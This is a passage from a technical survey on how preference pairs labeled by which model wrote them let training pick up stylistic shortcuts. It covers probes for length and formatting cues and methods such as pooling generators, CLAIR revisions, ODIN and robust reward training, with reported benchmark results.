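In Geng and colleagues' experiment, replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's didn't improve the student overall. Letting a judge overrule the source should help more when the developer has ranked the generators wrongly for the quality in question, as can happen with safety or honesty. If the favored generator gives the better response only 40% of the time, the judge with 70% accuracy is right 78% of the time when it disagrees with the source rule.

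## How can the source cue be weakened?

The most promising way to weaken a source cue is to make one response in each pair an edited version of the other, so the two share most of their style. Using more generators has helped a little. Researchers have tested most changes to the training method only against length and formatting cues, so the effect of these changes on other source cues is largely unknown.

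### Auditing the data

Before training, a developer can look for source cues with a *probe*, a simple classifier that receives only the length and formatting of two responses and predicts which one is chosen. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines seven features that such a probe could use: length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks, links, emojis and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

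If the probe is almost always right, a student could fit the labels without using the content. A result near 50% is less conclusive, because Sun and colleagues could identify a text's source almost as well from its words alone. The developer should also run the probe separately on each subject, since opposite habits can cancel out in the overall result.

The single-feature accuracy from the theory section then shows which features matter. Calculating it takes only two percentages, and it also works for judged data. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 32% of the responses that GPT-4 preferred and 9% of the others, so bold text alone predicts GPT-4's choice 61% of the time. In a set of human choices, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the others, so it predicts the choice 52% of the time. Length alone predicted 82% of the labels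 in Curci and colleagues' Qwen pairs.

A cue with low accuracy can still do harm. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a strong formatting bias by adding biased pairs, amounting to less than 1% of the data, to a dataset without that bias. If 1% of pairs have a feature only in the chosen response, and the feature is balanced in the rest, it predicts the label with 50.5% accuracy overall. The developer should therefore also check how often the feature predicts the label in pairs where only one response has it.

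### Auditing the trained model

A probe shows which cues are available, and other tests can show whether a model relies on them. These tests work on a reward model or the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO.

One test uses only pairs in which the weaker generator gave the better response. A program can find such pairs in math or coding data, and people can find them elsewhere. If the model ranks far fewer than half of these pairs correctly, it is following the source. A result near 50% means it can't tell which response is better. A result well above 50% is good evidence that it learned something about quality. The test doesn't need much data, because 400 pairs give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

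*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test for length. An ordinary reward model matched people's choices on 70.1% of pairs overall. It matched them on 86.8% of pairs when people preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one.

The developer can also score both responses again after another model rewrites them in the same style. A sharp drop in accuracy would suggest that the scores depended on wording or formatting. If accuracy holds, the scoring model probably uses content, although traces of the source can survive a paraphrase. The rewriting model may also correct mistakes or add new ones, so the developer has to check that the substance stayed the same.

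Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggest an easier test in *RRM*. They show the model the same two responses with an unrelated prompt. If the model still strongly prefers one, the preference can't come from how well that response meets the request. It could come from style, or from a general quality such as correct arithmetic.

### Using more generators

With a fixed pair of generators, a habit that separates them predicts the label in the same direction throughout the dataset. Curci and colleagues' second proposition describes what happens when the generators vary. Let $\Delta_i$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have a feature, minus the same share for the rejected generator, for pair $i$. The feature's accuracy across the dataset is then

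$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\text{average of } \Delta_i\big|.$$

Suppose that three pairs of generators each supply a third of the data, and that their gaps in the use of numbered lists are +0.8, −0.6 and +0.1. Choosing the response with a list is right 90% of the time in the first pair's data and 20% of the time in the second's. The average gap is 0.1, so across the dataset this choice is right 55% of the time.

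The generator pairs have to vary within each subject. If the first pair answered all the math prompts and the second answered all the coding prompts, a student could learn to prefer lists in math and avoid them in code.

The accuracy falls to 50% only if the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool of models. If stronger models generally write longer answers, adding generators won't remove length as a cue. A student could also learn to recognize each generator. If the developer always ranks the generators in the same order, a student that knows the order can still predict every label. Pooling therefore doesn't eliminate the shortcut, but this rule is harder to learn than a preference for lists.

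Curci and colleagues tested pooling with nine generators from seven model families. Size is a poor guide across families, so they sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP. The middle tier included a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and the bottom tier included the older 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2. For each prompt they picked two tiers at random, drew a model from each, and labeled the higher tier's answer as chosen. They also tried a pool of the seven models from their earlier experiments, ranked by size. The table shows the average change on seven benchmarks:

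| Student | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators worked better than using single pairs for three of the four students, but it closed only about 28% of the average gap to judged data. Almost all of the improvement was on IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the students gained an average of 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with single pairs.

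The result is hard to credit to weaker source cues. The researchers had ranked the generators by IFEval score, and the top tier averaged 74% while the bottom tier averaged 30%. The students may have improved at following instructions because the chosen and rejected answers differed so much in that skill. The seven-generator pool is a cleaner comparison because it reuses the models from the single pairs, and it beat those pairs by only about 0.2 points on average.

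### Editing one response into the other

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) reduced the differences within each pair. In their method, CLAIR, the student answers a prompt and GPT-4 Turbo revises the answer, with instructions to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the student had counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. The revision corrected the number and kept the answer's outline.

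CLAIR still labels partly by source, because nobody checks that the revision is better than the student's original. But its paired responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising the student's. Any text before the first edit is identical in both responses, so it has the same probability and cancels out of the standard DPO loss, whatever its style.

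The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 30,000 pairs of each kind. They used DPO and several other losses, including APO-zero, a form of Anchored Preference Optimization that explicitly raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The table gives the change in percentage points on two 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers:

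| Chosen and rejected responses | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revision over student's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two of the student's answers, judged | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Two other models' answers, judged | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new answer over student's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

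The last row is an ordinary source label. It uses the same two generators as CLAIR, but it made the student worse with both losses, while CLAIR improved the student. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's new answers raised the June score by 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were not bad training data. This suggests that uncontrolled differences between the two responses caused the decline.

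The evidence that CLAIR is better than judging is weaker. With DPO, judged pairs of the student's own answers did better on both the June and August versions of the test. With APO-zero, CLAIR led by 3.0 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August version. Each figure is the best of 18 saved versions of the model, and the June test has only 988 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, judged pairs of the student's own answers gave the best result.

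Editing doesn't remove every cue either. Students trained on CLAIR pairs with DPO or APO-zero wrote answers that were 500 to 1,000 characters longer on average, so the revisions may have taught them to write more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how much text the responses shared, but not how easily a classifier could tell a revision from an original. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much or broke the required format, which left 29,000 of 32,000 pairs.

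CLAIR also loses the low cost of source labels, because it needs a call to a strong model for every pair, as judging does, and that model has to write a full answer instead of only a verdict. Small edits are unlikely to help when the student's whole approach is wrong.

### Changing how the model trains

In every run, Curci and colleagues used *length normalization*, which reduces DPO's bias toward length, so their experiments also test it against source cues. Their size-labeled pairs still did worse than judged data on average, even when the generators wrote answers of similar length. They didn't run ordinary DPO for comparison, so it is unclear whether normalization helped.

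*ODIN* gives a reward model two scores, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). During training the model predicts people's choices from the sum of the two, with an added penalty

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $L$ is a response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The penalty pushes information about length out of the quality score and into the length score. A further penalty keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

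This reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar answer lengths, GPT-4 and human raters preferred language models trained with this reward over models trained with an ordinary reward.

The reward model still favored longer responses. It agreed with people on 82.4% of pairs where they preferred the longer response, but on only 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, which implies that the quality score favored it in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A score can be uncorrelated with length across many prompts and still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

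*ODIN* reports tests of its method only against length. Applying the method to sources requires a measurable stand-in for each generator's habits. When Yang and colleagues added a score for the generator's win rate in their EmoPrefer study, the remaining content score did no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues' *robust reward training* adds pairs that contain responses to other prompts. If only one response was written for the prompt, it is labeled the winner, even if it was the rejected response in its original pair. If neither was, the pair is labeled a tie. If bold text is common among chosen responses, it will therefore also appear in responses that lose or tie.

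The same additions would weaken a source label. Combining one original pair with two others gives 15 possible comparisons for the first prompt, nine of which have a winner. The stronger generator's response wins three of those nine, the weaker generator's response wins two, and in the other four both responses come from the same generator. Recognizing the source, and guessing when both responses share one, would predict 56% of the winners on average instead of all of them. But a flexible network could learn to check first whether each response fits the prompt and use the source only when both do, because the original source-labeled pairs would still reward that rule.

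When Liu and colleagues tested the method on a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, the model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with DPO on this reward model's preferences had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. These are large gains, but the experiments targeted length and formatting and didn't use source labels.

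*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also adds training examples, but generates them by looking for cases where the reward model fails. For source-labeled data, finding these failures would probably require evidence of quality beyond the labels, because the source alone determines the labels.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to explain which differences between two responses matter before choosing one. The judge lists the differences and marks each one as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. For the training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so it couldn't invent criteria to justify a first impression.

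The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning. It earned a reward only if its verdict was correct, and a larger one if its reasons also matched a reference list. When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the share of judgments that were right without matching reasons rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. When matching reasons earned extra reward, the share fell to 5.1%. A language model had prepared the reference reasons, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model. The judge's labels, used for DPO, raised a Qwen 2.5 7B model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 36.2% to 42.5%.

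RightDiff's tests also concern length and formatting, not the identity of the generator. It uses the text of both responses, so a developer who adopts it replaces source labels with content labels. It might be more useful for auditing a sample of source-labeled pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

Another option is to keep only pairs with a large measured difference in quality. In *Decomposing the Delta*, training on just 1,000 such pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points on easier math and 2.3 on harder math. This reduces the amount of training but not the amount of judging, because the judge rated each answer five times before the researchers selected any pairs.

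Selecting pairs this way can remove wrong labels, but it doesn't weaken the source cue, because the larger model's answer is still the chosen one in every remaining pair. If the pairs with the largest difference in quality also differ most in style, the cue becomes easier to learn.

A developer who has already collected judgments can use them to balance the sources so that each generator in a pairing wins equally often, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Suppose the stronger generator gives the better answer in 80% of 100,000 pairs, and a judge is right 90% of the time regardless of the source. The judge will prefer the weaker generator's answer in 26,000 pairs. If the developer keeps those and 26,000 of the others, each generator wins half of the remaining 52,000 pairs, so knowing the source no longer helps predict the label. However, 8,000 of the 26,000 labels favoring the weaker generator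 would be wrong, so this approach needs a very accurate judge or several judges who agree.

Mixing source-labeled and judged pairs, as the Olmo 3 developers did for their Instruct model, is simpler but less thorough. If a style mark has a gap of 0.8 in half the data and no gap in the other half, its accuracy at predicting the label falls from 90% to 70% overall. The student may still learn the cue from the source-labeled half. The source cue disappears when the student writes both answers and a reward model ranks them, as in the safety experiments, but the labels then come from judging content.

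### What is lost with the cue

All of these methods risk removing quality along with the source cue. A stronger model may organize its explanations more clearly, which helps readers but also makes it easier for a classifier to identify the model.

Even correctness is a source cue. If one generator is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, any score that depends only on correctness and favors right answers will average higher for the first. Forcing the score to be unrelated to the source would therefore prevent it from rewarding correct answers. A developer has to decide which differences to remove, and that requires someone to examine the content.
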